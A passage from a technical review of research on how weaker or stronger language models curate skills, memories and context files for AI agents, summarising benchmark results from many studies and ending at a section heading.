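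SkillsBench is too small to rank curators. One task is worth 1.2 points, so the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst scores there is fewer than three tasks. Qwen3.5-9B was the worst of the seven curators for Opus, at 26.7%, and the best for Sonnet, at 31.4%. Sonnet fell from 24.4% to 22.1% with each of three other curators, including the 235-billion-parameter one. Some curators may suit some executors better than others, but luck on a handful of tasks would also explain these results.

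The scoring method may also make curators look more alike than they are. Lin and colleagues scored every task before the curator saw the attempt, so that no curator was rewarded for memorising answers. But the average includes the first tasks, which the executor attempted with little or no guidance from any curator. The gap between two mature repositories could therefore be larger than the gap between their average scores.

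The experiment also doesn't measure which lessons the curators discarded. In the invented example of 1,000 trajectories, the operator lost 32 successful tasks because the weak curator missed lessons. That is 3.2 points over 1,000 later tasks, about the same as the largest gap between curators in the experiment. So a curator can miss most of the advanced lessons while the average gap stays small, if few tasks need those lessons. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to compare the lessons each curator left out when reading the same trajectories.

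Strong executors usually open and follow the guidance they get. Opus 4.6 opened a skill in 96% of its SkillsBench attempts and followed it in 76% of those, according to a model that reviewed the records. Qwen3-32B opened one in 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those. Weaker executors also drifted further from the instructions as an attempt went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it loaded a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. A strong executor is therefore well placed to benefit from a weak curator's good lessons, but it will probably follow the bad ones just as closely.

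### Training a small curator for the job

Lin and colleagues prompted every curator without training it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the small curator in SkillOS, Qwen3-8B. In both studies, the curator only wrote and maintained the guidance.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. As described earlier, the curator practises on groups of related tasks. To form the groups for household and shopping tasks, the researchers used the benchmarks' own task types. For mathematics they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each problem with its topic and common pitfalls, and then grouped problems with similar labels. Each group starts with an empty repository, and at the end of it the curator receives a reward with four parts:

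reward = later success + 1.0 × valid edits + 0.1 × content quality + 0.05 × brevity

Later success is the share of tasks after the first that the executor solves; it attempts the first with an empty repository. Valid edits is the share of the curator's commands that the software could carry out. Content quality is a score from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which reads the edits and estimates how useful they will be. Brevity is 1 minus the ratio of the repository's length to the length of what the curator read, so a curator that copies whole trajectories scores close to zero.

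The software runs the same group of tasks eight times, and the curator's varying choices produce eight different repositories. Training then compares each run's reward with the average of the eight. If the executor solves six of nine later tasks in one run, and the average is four and a half, training makes all the edits in that run more likely. Some of those edits were probably useless, but over many rounds useless edits should appear about as often in bad runs as in good ones.

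Unusually, this procedure penalises some false rejections. If the curator keeps a lesson in two of eight runs and the executor does better in those two, the reward favours keeping it. But if the curator overlooks a lesson in all eight runs, the lesson makes no difference between them, so training cannot teach the curator to keep it.

ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, gives the clearest results. These are success rates in percent on 140 test tasks:

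| Executor | No guidance | Untrained Qwen3-8B curates | Untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro curates | Trained Qwen3-8B curates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

The bottom row shows how a weak curator affects a strong executor. Before training, the small curator raised Gemini's success rate by 4.3 points, a third of the 12.9 points that Gemini gained by curating for itself. After training, it raised the rate by 13.8 points. This was about equal to Gemini's own result, since the 0.9-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The two curators were also about equal on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Gemini succeeded 41.3% of the time with the trained curator and 41.0% with its own guidance. On mathematics and science questions, the trained curator was ahead,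 at 88.6% against 85.4%.

The curator trained only with Qwen3-8B as its executor, but what it learned carried over to the stronger executor, Gemini. Guidance written by Gemini helped the smallest executor no more than guidance from the untrained small model did. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a frontier model writes guidance suited to an agent as capable as itself, and that a small agent cannot use it.

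The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, with Qwen3-8B in both roles. Grouping the tasks mattered most. With tasks in random order, the success rate fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, presumably because a lesson was seldom tested on a task that could show how useful it was. Without the quality score the rate was 58.6%, and without the brevity score it was 60.0%.

Early in training, nearly all the curator's edits inserted new skills, often padded with general tips. Later it revised existing skills more often and specified how to handle failures and when to depart from the usual procedure. It also wrote more skills about general strategy, such as how to check a result or plan a fallback. These benefits require training, which took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors for the household version.

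### Letting the curator choose later

A trained curator still has to decide what to keep before it knows the next task. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing whole trajectories and curating only when a new task arrives. A search function finds past trajectories whose task descriptions resemble that of the new task. The curator reads these trajectories and the new task, then writes a short briefing for the executor. The system then discards the briefing and keeps the trajectories.

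The curator can therefore draw different lessons from the same stored household trajectory when two tasks retrieve it. In an example from the paper, one task is to put a hot potato in the fridge, and the curator extracts guidance on heating an object before placing it. The other is to put a newspaper on the sofa, so it extracts guidance on checking the destination.

Curating late also makes training simpler. The curator writes a briefing, the executor attempts the task, and the result is the reward, so there is no need to group related tasks or wait for a later one.

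Zhou and colleagues compared this arrangement, across several executors, with ReasoningBank and SkillOS, two earlier systems that write guidance in advance. The table gives success rates in percent with GPT-5.4 as the executor. The third benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The weak model wrote the guidance and, in SkillOS, also maintained it. The executor judged which attempts had succeeded.

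| Method | Curator | ALFWorld | WebShop | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 62.6 | 32.6 | 65.0 |
| ReasoningBank | Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| ReasoningBank | GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| SkillOS, untrained | Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.3 |
| SkillOS, untrained | GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Just-in-time, untrained | Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 39.3 | 68.9 |
| Just-in-time, untrained | GPT-5.4 | 83.3 | 47.5 | 75.6 |
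| Just-in-time, trained | Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 45.4 | not tested |

On the first two benchmarks, writing guidance after seeing the task made up for a large difference in capability. An untrained 8-billion-parameter curator that knew the task did at least as well as GPT-5.4 writing in advance. Its lead on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs, but its lead on WebShop is clear.

In a further test that suggests why, the researchers still let the small curator see the task before writing guidance, but had a model condense each trajectory before storing it. This lowered success by 1.7 to 2.9 points on ALFWorld and by 6.8 to 8.2 points on WebShop, depending on the executor. The condensed versions evidently left out details that a later task needed and that the curator could not recover.

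Because the system keeps the original trajectories, a curator that overlooks the useful part of one can look again when the next similar task comes up, and so can any better curator that replaces it. The system can still lose useful experience because it stores only the attempts that the executor judges successful. It discards good attempts that the executor misjudges as failures, along with the lessons in real failures. However, storing every attempt with a label made results worse by 1.5 to 3.4 points, because the untrained small curator could not ignore the failed attempts.

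With the trained curator, the executor reads about 9,800 tokens per household task, compared with 19,700 under ReasoningBank. But the curator has to read several raw trajectories before every task, which makes a cheap curator more attractive.

Training helped the small curator a great deal, as it did in SkillOS, and most of what it learned again carried over to a stronger executor. GPT-5.4 reached 86.7% on ALFWorld with a curator trained with Qwen3-8B as the executor, and 88.1% with one trained with GPT-5.4 itself. On WebShop, however, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with briefings it wrote for itself than with the trained curator's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with its own, succeeding 61.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% with the trained curator's.

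### Guidance drawn from a weaker agent's mistakes

In the experiments so far, the experience came from the strong executor. After an upgrade, the repository comes from the attempts of an older, weaker executor. Three studies found that this experience worked well for a stronger executor, although one would expect it to be poorer.

Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMentor*, trained a curator, called the mentor, that looks for an executor's recurring failures. The mentor explores a simulated environment and makes up test tasks, which the executor and a strong reference model both attempt. The mentor picks the task where the executor falls furthest behind the reference model, writes several versions of a skill to correct the failure, and has the executor retry the task with each one. The best version enters the repository only if it raises the executor's score on that task by more than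 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every skill in the repository has therefore improved the executor's score at least once, which is a stricter test than a curator's own opinion.

The researchers built a repository around each of eight executors and then gave every repository to every executor. The roles of mentor and judge stayed the same, and the weak part was the executor whose failures the skills correct. This is the part of the resulting table that covers the four Qwen3.5 models, with success rates in percent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps:

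| Repository built around | Used by 9B | Used by 4B | Used by 2B | Used by 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repository | 30.0 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 |
| 9B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 24.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B | 40.3 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 14.9 |
| 2B | 41.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 16.6 |
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 24.3 |

The 9-billion-parameter executor did equally well with all four repositories, including the one built around a model one-fifteenth its size. Guidance lost much more value when it passed from a larger model to a smaller one. The smallest model reached 24.3% with skills that corrected its own failures, but only 17.1% with skills built around the largest model. The second benchmark, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly, showed the same pattern.

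Bao and colleagues suggest that a weak executor fails in more ways, so the mentor finds more to correct and the repository covers more cases. The repository for the 4-billion-parameter model had 42 skills, while the one for the 9-billion-parameter model had 29. The extra skills dealt mostly with calling tools and filling in their parameters.

The table supports only part of that explanation. The 9-billion-parameter executor did no better with broader repositories than with its own narrower one. The extra skills seem not to have hurt it, and all the repositories probably shared the core skills it needed. Because 9 billion parameters is small, the experiment cannot show whether a frontier model would benefit much from the same files.

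Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, found a case where the weaker model's guidance was better than the stronger model's own. The task was writing screenplays for short online dramas. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduces a professional script to an outline without dialogue or physical action. The model in training writes a full script from the outline, Gemini compares this draft with the original, and the model in training uses the comparison to revise a library of writing rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 each built a library this way from five stories. Sonnet therefore wrote the drafts its library was based on and also wrote and maintained the rules, but Gemini judged the drafts.

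Opus 4.8 then wrote 385 episodes of unseen stories with each library. The researchers considered one direction better on six measures, and Sonnet's library did significantly better on five of them. With Sonnet's rules, characters physically used an important prop in 73% of Opus's episodes, compared with 60% under Opus's own rules and 56% with none. Conflict began in the first moments of 79% of episodes, compared with 74% and 68%.

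The two libraries differ in a way that fits the explanation from mistakes. Opus seldom made basic errors, so it wrote few basic rules and gave 63% of its text to particular genres, compared with 43% for Sonnet. Sonnet kept failing at fundamentals and kept tightening its rules about them. It revised each file a median of 19 times, compared with 4 for Opus. Its library had 0.67 rules with a numerical limit per thousand characters, such as a cap on turns of dialogue before something physical happens, and Opus's had 0.13. The one measure on which Opus's own library came out ahead was endings that cut off in mid-action. Opus had been weak at these to begin with, so it had mistakes of its own to learn from. (The difference between the libraries on that measure was not statistically significant.)

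A separate comparison shows that the mistakes matter. Sonnet also wrote rules from 20 professional scripts without drafting anything first. It produced 131 files of rules, but the share of episodes with a sharp ending was 32%, about the same as with no rules. After Sonnet learned from its own failed drafts of the same stories, it had only 23 files, and the share rose to 67%. The writer was the same model both times. Polished scripts contain good technique, but Sonnet couldn't tell from them which techniques it was failing to use.

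There are two reasons for caution about the Opus result. First, Sonnet's library pushed Opus past the professional scripts on all six measures, sometimes by a wide margin, and exceeding the professional rates is not obviously better. Only 57% of the professional episodes used a prop, and only 59% opened with conflict. The researchers did not ask readers to choose between Opus's two sets of scripts. Second, the advantage of Sonnet's library did not extend to a third model. Kimi K2.6 improved with both its own library and Sonnet's, but its own gave significantly better results on two measures and Sonnet's on only one.

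Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came across a similar effect in *Skill Transfer* while trying to help weak agents. They started with Anthropic's public skill for editing spreadsheets, which raised GPT-5.4's success rate on a spreadsheet benchmark from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. They suspected that the skill left out steps that a strong model takes without being told.

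To find those steps, they had a strong and a weak agent attempt the same tasks and turned both records into sequences of labelled actions, such as preparing, checking a result or recovering from an error. A model compared the sequences to find steps that the weak agent skipped, did badly or took in the wrong order. In one case, the weak agent stopped checking when the spreadsheet recalculated without an error message, and never reopened the file to look at the cells it had changed. Another model then added the missing instruction to the skill. The process ran for up to six rounds and kept the version of the skill that most helped the weak agent on a separate set of tasks.

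GPT-5.4 mini rose to 51.5% with the revised skill. The same skill raised GPT-5.4 from 67.5% to 81.3%, though nobody had revised it for that model. A version adapted for the older GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.4 to 76.5%. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 had already learned the missing steps but did not always take them, and that written instructions made it more consistent.

The weak model only supplied the failed attempts, and GPT-5.4 did the comparing and editing, so the experiment gives no support for using a weak model to write guidance. The researchers also did not run the same process on GPT-5.4's own failures as a control. Some of the 13.8-point gain may therefore come from several rounds of careful editing on similar tasks, regardless of which model made the mistakes.

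Still, these three studies make it plausible that old records are worth keeping when the agent is upgraded. A weak agent makes an error often enough for a curator to notice it and write a rule against it, and a strong agent that makes the same error one time in ten still benefits from that rule. However, this process mainly produces ordinary lessons, and any method the weak agent never tried would have to come from the curator or a reference model.

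### How much does a stronger curator add?

Training and timing can both make up for a weak curator, so the fairest test of capability alone is to compare untrained curators that use the same method. The stronger model does better in most of these comparisons.

Bao and colleagues replaced their trained mentor with three untrained ones of increasing size. For the 9-billion-parameter executor, success on AppWorld rose from 30.0% with no skills to 34.0% with a 4-billion-parameter mentor, 36.1% with Qwen3.6-Flash and 37.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The order was the same for all three executors tested and on both benchmarks. The weak mentor had to find the failures as well as write and maintain the skills. Success was highest, at 41.0%, with a trained 4-billion-parameter mentor, so training again had a larger effect than size.

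The differences can be larger when the executor is a frontier model. Under ReasoningBank, GPT-5.4 gained 7.2 points on ALFWorld with the untrained small curator's notes and 15.3 points with its own. On τ²-bench's telephone company tasks, which involve long procedures and company policies, GPT-5.4 succeeded 50.2% of the time with no guidance, 61.6% with its own notes and 46.5% with the small model's. A gap remained even when the curator could see the task first, with GPT-5.4 succeeding 72.6% of the time with its own briefings and 57.9% with the small model's. The airline tasks showed no such pattern, and no form of guidance clearly helped.

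These results conflict less with those of Lin and colleagues than they first appear to. If a weak curator delivers half of the available benefit, the operator loses 7 or 8 points when good guidance would add 15, but only 1 or 2 when it would add 3. Opus 4.6 gained so little from any curator that a difference of this kind would be hard to detect. On MCP-Atlas, the small curator did deliver about half the benefit that Opus got from its own guidance. But the proportion varies widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the two curators helped Opus equally, and under SkillOS on WebShop, GPT-5.4 did worse with its own skills than with the small model's. Still, an operator has more reason to worry about a weak curator when the agent gains a lot from stored guidance than when it gains almost nothing.

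Maintaining guidance may be a harder test of a curator than writing it. *VisCurate* (Ishraq, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as maintainers of a library of 100 skills, each a piece of code that performs an image-editing operation such as cropping or blurring. The researchers damaged the library in known ways by adding duplicates, introducing bugs, and giving some skills misleading names and descriptions. Each model then had up to 200 actions to repair each of 300 damaged libraries. Even the strongest model made only about half of the necessary repairs.

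A skill's text can be a poor guide to what it does. Two kinds of blur give the same result at low settings and different results at high ones, so merging them would silently change the library's behaviour. Methods that compared names, descriptions or source code accepted up to five out of six of these deceptive merges. A program that ran both operations on the same test images accepted none, and the researchers required its approval before any such edit took effect. That check prevented unsupported merges, but it could not make up for repairs that a curator never proposed. The benchmark did not include an executor, so it does not measure how much the unrepaired half would have harmed an agent that relied on the library.

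## When does a weaker model's guidance make a stronger agent worse?

A weak curator's guidance usually helps a strong executor, though less than a strong curator's would. Occasionally it makes the executor do worse than it would with no guidance. The harmful guidance is often accurate and may have passed a fair test, but it suits a different executor or a different task.

### A small model's spreadsheet skills

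The clearest case comes from *WikiSkill*, a Google Research paper in which Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models of several sizes build up skills from their own experience, then gave some of those models' skills to the others.

The process runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, the executor attempts a set of training tasks with the skills it has so far. A maintainer then reads up to eight of the trajectories, at most five failures and three successes, and updates a wiki, which is a collection of short pages on recurring mistakes and on methods that worked. A proposer reads the wiki and at least four trajectories and suggests one change, either a new skill or an edit to an existing one. Finally, the executor attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the change in place, and the software applies a simple rule:

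keep the change if validation score > best validation score so far

If the score is equal or lower, the software restores the earlier skills. The wiki records the rejected proposal so that the proposer can avoid repeating it. In a household simulation, for example, one agent kept picking objects up, examining them and putting them back. The first proposal, a skill about acting toward the goal, did not raise the score, so the software rejected it. The second proposal, a concrete rule never to return an item to the place it came from, passed.

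The rule rejects most proposals. Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model at 4 billion parameters, made eight proposals per run, and about three passed. In those runs it supplied the experience, wrote and maintained the skills, and took the validation test. Only the judgments of whether it had succeeded came from outside the model, because the benchmarks have known answers.

The table shows how larger models performed with the small model's skills on two of the five benchmarks. Figures are success rates in percent.

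| Executor | Spreadsheets, no skills | Spreadsheets, 4B model's skills | Spreadsheets, own skills | Mathematics, no skills | Mathematics, 4B model's skills | Mathematics, own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 29.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 73.1 | 56.7 |
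| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 76.6 | 33.0 | 67.5 | 72.6 |

On spreadsheets, the better an executor did without skills, the less it gained or the more it lost from using the small model's skills. The small model, which has 4 billion parameters, gained 6.5 percentage points from them. The two larger Qwen models' scores barely changed, while Gemma lost 11.2 points and Gemini lost 32.4, leaving Gemini slightly below the small model when both used these skills. On mathematics, every larger model gained more from the small model's skills than the small model did, and three of the four did better with them than with their own.

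Tang and colleagues examined the failed spreadsheet runs and found two causes. First, the skills contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python as single-line commands and following set rules for converting text. These kept the small model's programs from crashing, but they also kept Gemini from writing one complete script for the whole task, which it does well. Second, the skills split diagnosing problems into many small steps. Gemini followed them, made redundant tool calls, and sometimes reached the interaction limit before finishing. The researchers did not remove either cause to measure its effect separately.

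Neither cause could have applied in the mathematics test, where models answer multiple-choice questions in one step without tools. There are no commands to restrict, and a model can't run out of interactions. The models also had similar scores at the start, from 28% to 34%, so the small model was hardly a weak curator for mathematics by the definition used here. A mistake it learned to avoid was probably one that Gemini made too.

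However, a gap in ability does not always lead to harm. On household tasks without skills, the small model succeeded 24.4% of the time and Gemma 50.4%. The small model's skills raised Gemma's success rate to 66.9%, slightly above the 64.4% Gemma reached with its own skills. Across four larger executors and five benchmarks, the small model's skills lowered the success rate in 5 of 20 combinations, and only the two large spreadsheet losses exceeded 1.2 points.

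Qwen-3.6-27B had the same success rate on spreadsheets with the small model's skills as with none, so an operator who compared only those two conditions would see no harm. But the model reached 81.7% with skills it had developed for itself, 41 points higher than with the small model's skills.

### Curators trained with a different executor

Gemini's case involved skills that one model had tested on itself. Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, found a related problem in curators that had gone through training. They used the SkillOS method to train three curators, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each practised with a different executor, and the researchers then tried every curator with every executor. These are the success rates in percent on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with EASE, the researchers' own method, in the last column:

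| Executor | No guidance | Curator trained with Qwen3-8B | Curator trained with Qwen3-32B | Curator trained with GPT-OSS-120B | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 41.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.9 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 73.1 |

Each executor did better with the curator trained alongside it than with either of the other two. The same was true on WebShop and on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and a mismatched curator lowered scores by 2.3 to 10.0 points. The three curators started out identical, so differences in their general ability cannot explain this; each had learned what helps its own executor.

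The strongest executor, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 7.7 points on ALFWorld over no guidance, instead of 17.7, when it used the curator trained with the smallest executor. Averaged over the three benchmarks, five of the six mismatched pairs of curator and executor beat no guidance. In the exception, the smallest executor used the curator trained with the largest and scored 31.8, against 32.6 without guidance.

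Ouyang and colleagues' curator had practised only with a small executor, yet it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro as much as Gemini's own guidance did. This need not contradict the results above, because they compared it with untrained curators and not with one trained with Gemini, which might have helped more. The loss may also depend on when the curator writes. In the just-in-time experiment, where the curator sees the task before writing, a mismatched curator reduced GPT-5.4's performance on ALFWorld only slightly.

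EASE trains one curator and tells it how its current executor behaves, which avoids the expense of training a new curator for each executor and again with every upgrade. After each task, the software updates a short profile of the executor's last 16 tasks. It records figures such as how often the environment rejected the executor's actions, how many steps the executor took to recover, and how often it revisited places for no reason, ran out of steps, or retrieved skills. The software counts these from the logs without calling a model, and the profile adds about 250 tokens to the curator's input. The curator might write a skill that spells out what to check before acting if the executor keeps attempting impossible actions, while a shorter skill about general strategy may be more useful to an executor that already avoids them.

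Training follows SkillOS, except that the software picks one of three executors at random for each group of tasks. All runs of a group use the same executor, so no run can do better than another in its group because of a stronger executor. Xiong and Tan also changed which edits earn the curator credit. SkillOS credits every edit in a good run, but EASE credits only those that pass two checks.

The first check is whether a later task retrieved the skill that the edit added or changed, or would have retrieved a skill that the edit deleted. The second is whether the executor then behaved differently. The software compares the executor's sequence of actions with four earlier runs of the same task without skills. It measures the distance between two sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence.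 Because runs without skills also differ from one another, it subtracts that ordinary variation:

deviation = average distance from the runs without skills − average distance among the runs without skills

An edit passes if the deviation exceeds 0.05 on at least one later task that would retrieve the skill. For example, if the runs without skills differ from one another by 0.30 on average and the run with skills differs from them by 0.34, the deviation is 0.04 and the edit gets no credit. The checks show that behaviour changed while the skill was in view, but whether it improved has to be judged from the group's overall reward. Removing both checks lowered the success rate by 4.8 to 6.5 points.

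The resulting curator scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher on average than the three specialised ones, although two of those did slightly better on WebShop. It also helped three stronger executors not used in its training. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 rose from 60.2 without guidance to 69.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 63.1 to 71.9, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 66.7 to 75.1. With the best specialised curator, they scored 65.6, 69.2 and 73.0.

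Most of the improvement came from observing the executor. When the curator had no information about the executor, the success rate on ALFWorld fell by 7.5 to 9.5 points, below that of every matched specialised curator. Giving the curator only the executor's model family, size and similar facts recovered less than half of this loss. The profile on its own came within half a point of the full system. Freezing the profile after 64 tasks lowered the success rate by another 1.1 to 3.8 points, because the executor's behaviour changes as the repository grows.

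EASE is promising for operators who upgrade their executors, because the profile would describe the new model within a few tasks. However, Xiong and Tan began every test with an empty repository, so they did not test whether the curator would remove hundreds of skills that suited the previous model.

### Lessons that fit only one task

Some lessons fail even when the same agent writes and uses them, so those failures should not be blamed on a weak curator. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding from SkillsBench, whose tasks Lin and colleagues used to compare curators. Skills curated by people improved agents' performance in many fields, while skills that agents wrote for themselves gave little benefit on average. But the SkillsBench agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to draw on. Lei and colleagues wanted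 to know whether experience would make self-written skills more useful.

Their benchmark has 30 families of six tasks. One family involves collecting every page of results from a web service, much like the invented invoice case. The agent learns from the first three tasks in a family, and a separate call to a model turns its attempts and the checker's feedback into skills. The software then freezes the skills, and the agent attempts three harder tasks. One buries the need for the skill in a broader request, another offers a shortcut that would satisfy a superficial check, and the last requires combining the skill with others.

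The agents often improved on the tasks they had learned from but not on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and on 48.9% when it repeated them with its finished skills. On the harder tasks, the same skills lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%. That is a difference of five tasks out of 90, which could be chance for one model. But when the models revised their skills only after failures, eight of the ten did worse on the harder tasks, and the average over all ten fell by 2.6 points. When they revised after every attempt, the average rose by 0.4 points.

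Skills written by people were no safer in this test. The researchers gave some agents human-edited skills that covered the basic procedure but deliberately left gaps. When the agents could not revise these skills, success rates fell for seven of the ten models, and the average across all ten dropped by 2.4 points. An operator therefore should not assume from the SkillsBench result that every skill from a person will help, since an incomplete one can also mislead an agent.

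The most successful aid was a condensed record of the earlier attempts, with no lessons drawn from them. Agents given these records succeeded on 37.6% of the harder tasks, compared with 34.7% for agents given no aid. The skills had evidently lost details that the agents could have used. Strong models wrote many of those skills, so some of the harm and lost benefit in other experiments probably arose because lessons are hard to write, whatever the curator's ability.

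### Sound advice for a different task

Details that help with a similar task can get in the way on a different one. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories that came only from other benchmarks. GPT-5-mini carried out the tasks, judged its own attempts and wrote them up in four forms, from raw records of commands to short general insights. On average over six benchmarks, the insights raised the share of tasks GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts by 3.7 percentage points, and the raw records raised it by 1.1. On command-line tasks, the raw records lowered that share from 31.5% to 27.0%.

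Lei and colleagues found records of past attempts more useful than skills, whereas Kim and colleagues found them the least useful form of guidance. The results probably differ because of how closely the past tasks resembled the new ones. In SkillEvolBench, the records came from the same family of tasks, so a command that had worked before was likely to work again. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they came from an entirely different kind of programming.

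The researchers also examined tasks that the agent had solved without memories and failed with them. They sorted the failures into three types:

- **Misleading resemblance.** A memory looks similar to the new task but differs in structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- **False confidence from checks.** A memory recommends a way of checking the work, and the agent trusts that check in place of the task's actual requirements.
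- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent follows a routine that succeeded elsewhere even though the new task calls for something else.

In one case, the agent had to complete a C++ program that converts ages into years on other planets. It retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in the language R and copied the method of writing files from scratch. It therefore overwrote the existing C++ files without regard for their structure, and the program failed. In another case, the agent had to improve a maze-navigating agent and train it five times. It retrieved a memory that recommended checking for the necessary files before starting a resource-intensive experiment, and took this as a reason to do one quick trial run instead of the full training.

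The second memory is good advice, and a reviewer of the repository would have no reason to remove it. In the worked example of false admissions, each lesson was either useful or useless, but this lesson would help on one task and do damage on another.

Kim and colleagues also swapped memories between models on three of the benchmarks. GPT-5-mini succeeded 51.5% of the time without memories, 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's, and 54.3% with its own. The other two models are weaker on these benchmarks. Their general insights didn't lower GPT-5-mini's overall success rate, but they raised it by less than half as much as its own memories did.

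*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits many of these failures. The researchers classified what skills did for agents in a range of experiments. The skill gave the agent a steady procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and supplied a fact the agent lacked in only 4.5%. Skills failed when they rested on fragile assumptions, when the context was incompatible, or when the agent did not adapt them enough. A fixed procedure helps an agent that would otherwise wander, but it constrains an agent that has a better method of its own, as Gemini did with its complete scripts.

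### Guidance the agent did not need

Guidance also takes effort to follow, even when it is correct. Many software projects include an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, which gives coding agents a description of the project and instructions for building and testing it. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub have an AGENTS.md file. Coding tools can have the model read the code and write the file, and their makers recommend this.

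*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding tool and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Each model used a file it had written. With these files, the success rate fell by an average of 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but neither change was statistically significant. Costs rose significantly, by 20% and 23%. On the less familiar projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 46.5 steps per task with its own file and 40.7 with none.

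The agents followed the files' instructions. They explored more of the code and ran more tests, but this extra work seldom changed the outcome. Files written by the projects' own developers did significantly better than files written by models, though their 2.4-point advantage over having no file could be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent could not learn from the project's other documentation, such as unusual conventions.

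A smaller experiment suggests why the files helped so little. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 real tasks and found that context files made no measurable difference to correctness. The experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 points. The agents mostly failed at designing a feature or connecting it properly to the rest of the program, and knowledge about the project would not have prevented those mistakes.

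Neither experiment involved a weak curator, and the files came from reading code rather than from past attempts. But a curator that cannot tell which facts are obvious to a strong executor is likely to write a lot of this kind of guidance.

### As the repository grows

A weak curator's useless entries can also do harm when no executor follows them, because they make the useful ones harder to find in the list of headers. *SkillBrowser* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the number of headers, keeping the tasks, the model and the right skill the same. On a test of medical calculations, going from 4 headers to 32 reduced how often Qwen3-8B opened the right skill from 76.1% to 48.7%, and its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.6%.

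It is less clear how quickly the problem grows with the number of skills. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the damage occurred as the number rose from one to ten, and little changed between ten and thirty. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill. They more often decided that none was relevant and opened nothing, and weaker models were affected most. The added skills were chosen at random, which may have made them easy to tell apart from the right one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that accuracy in choosing a skill kept falling in tests with up to 200 skills. Accuracy was estimated to drop to half its maximum at about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the more capable model had no advantage, though both models are now old.

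More entries can also help. Kim and colleagues got better results as they enlarged the store of memories. A search function always passed their agent the three closest matches, so the agent never had to choose from a list. In that setup, a larger store is more likely to contain something relevant. The danger seems greatest when the executor has to read through the candidates itself.

Forcing the curator to write more helped some agents and hurt others. In one version of SkillEvolBench, every revision had to add or update at least one supporting file, such as a script or a table of examples. Opus 4.6's success rate on the harder tasks rose from 37.8% without skills to 40.0% with these fuller skills, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. The extra files probably preserved details from the original tasks that did not apply to new ones.

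Untrained weak curators seem prone to clutter. In Xiong and Tan's household tests, an untrained Qwen3-8B curator kept an average of 83 skills, and only 31% of the skills it added or revised were retrieved within the next 20 tasks. The specialised curators kept 58 skills and had a retrieval rate of 49%, while EASE kept 34 and had a rate of 67%.

### When to expect harm

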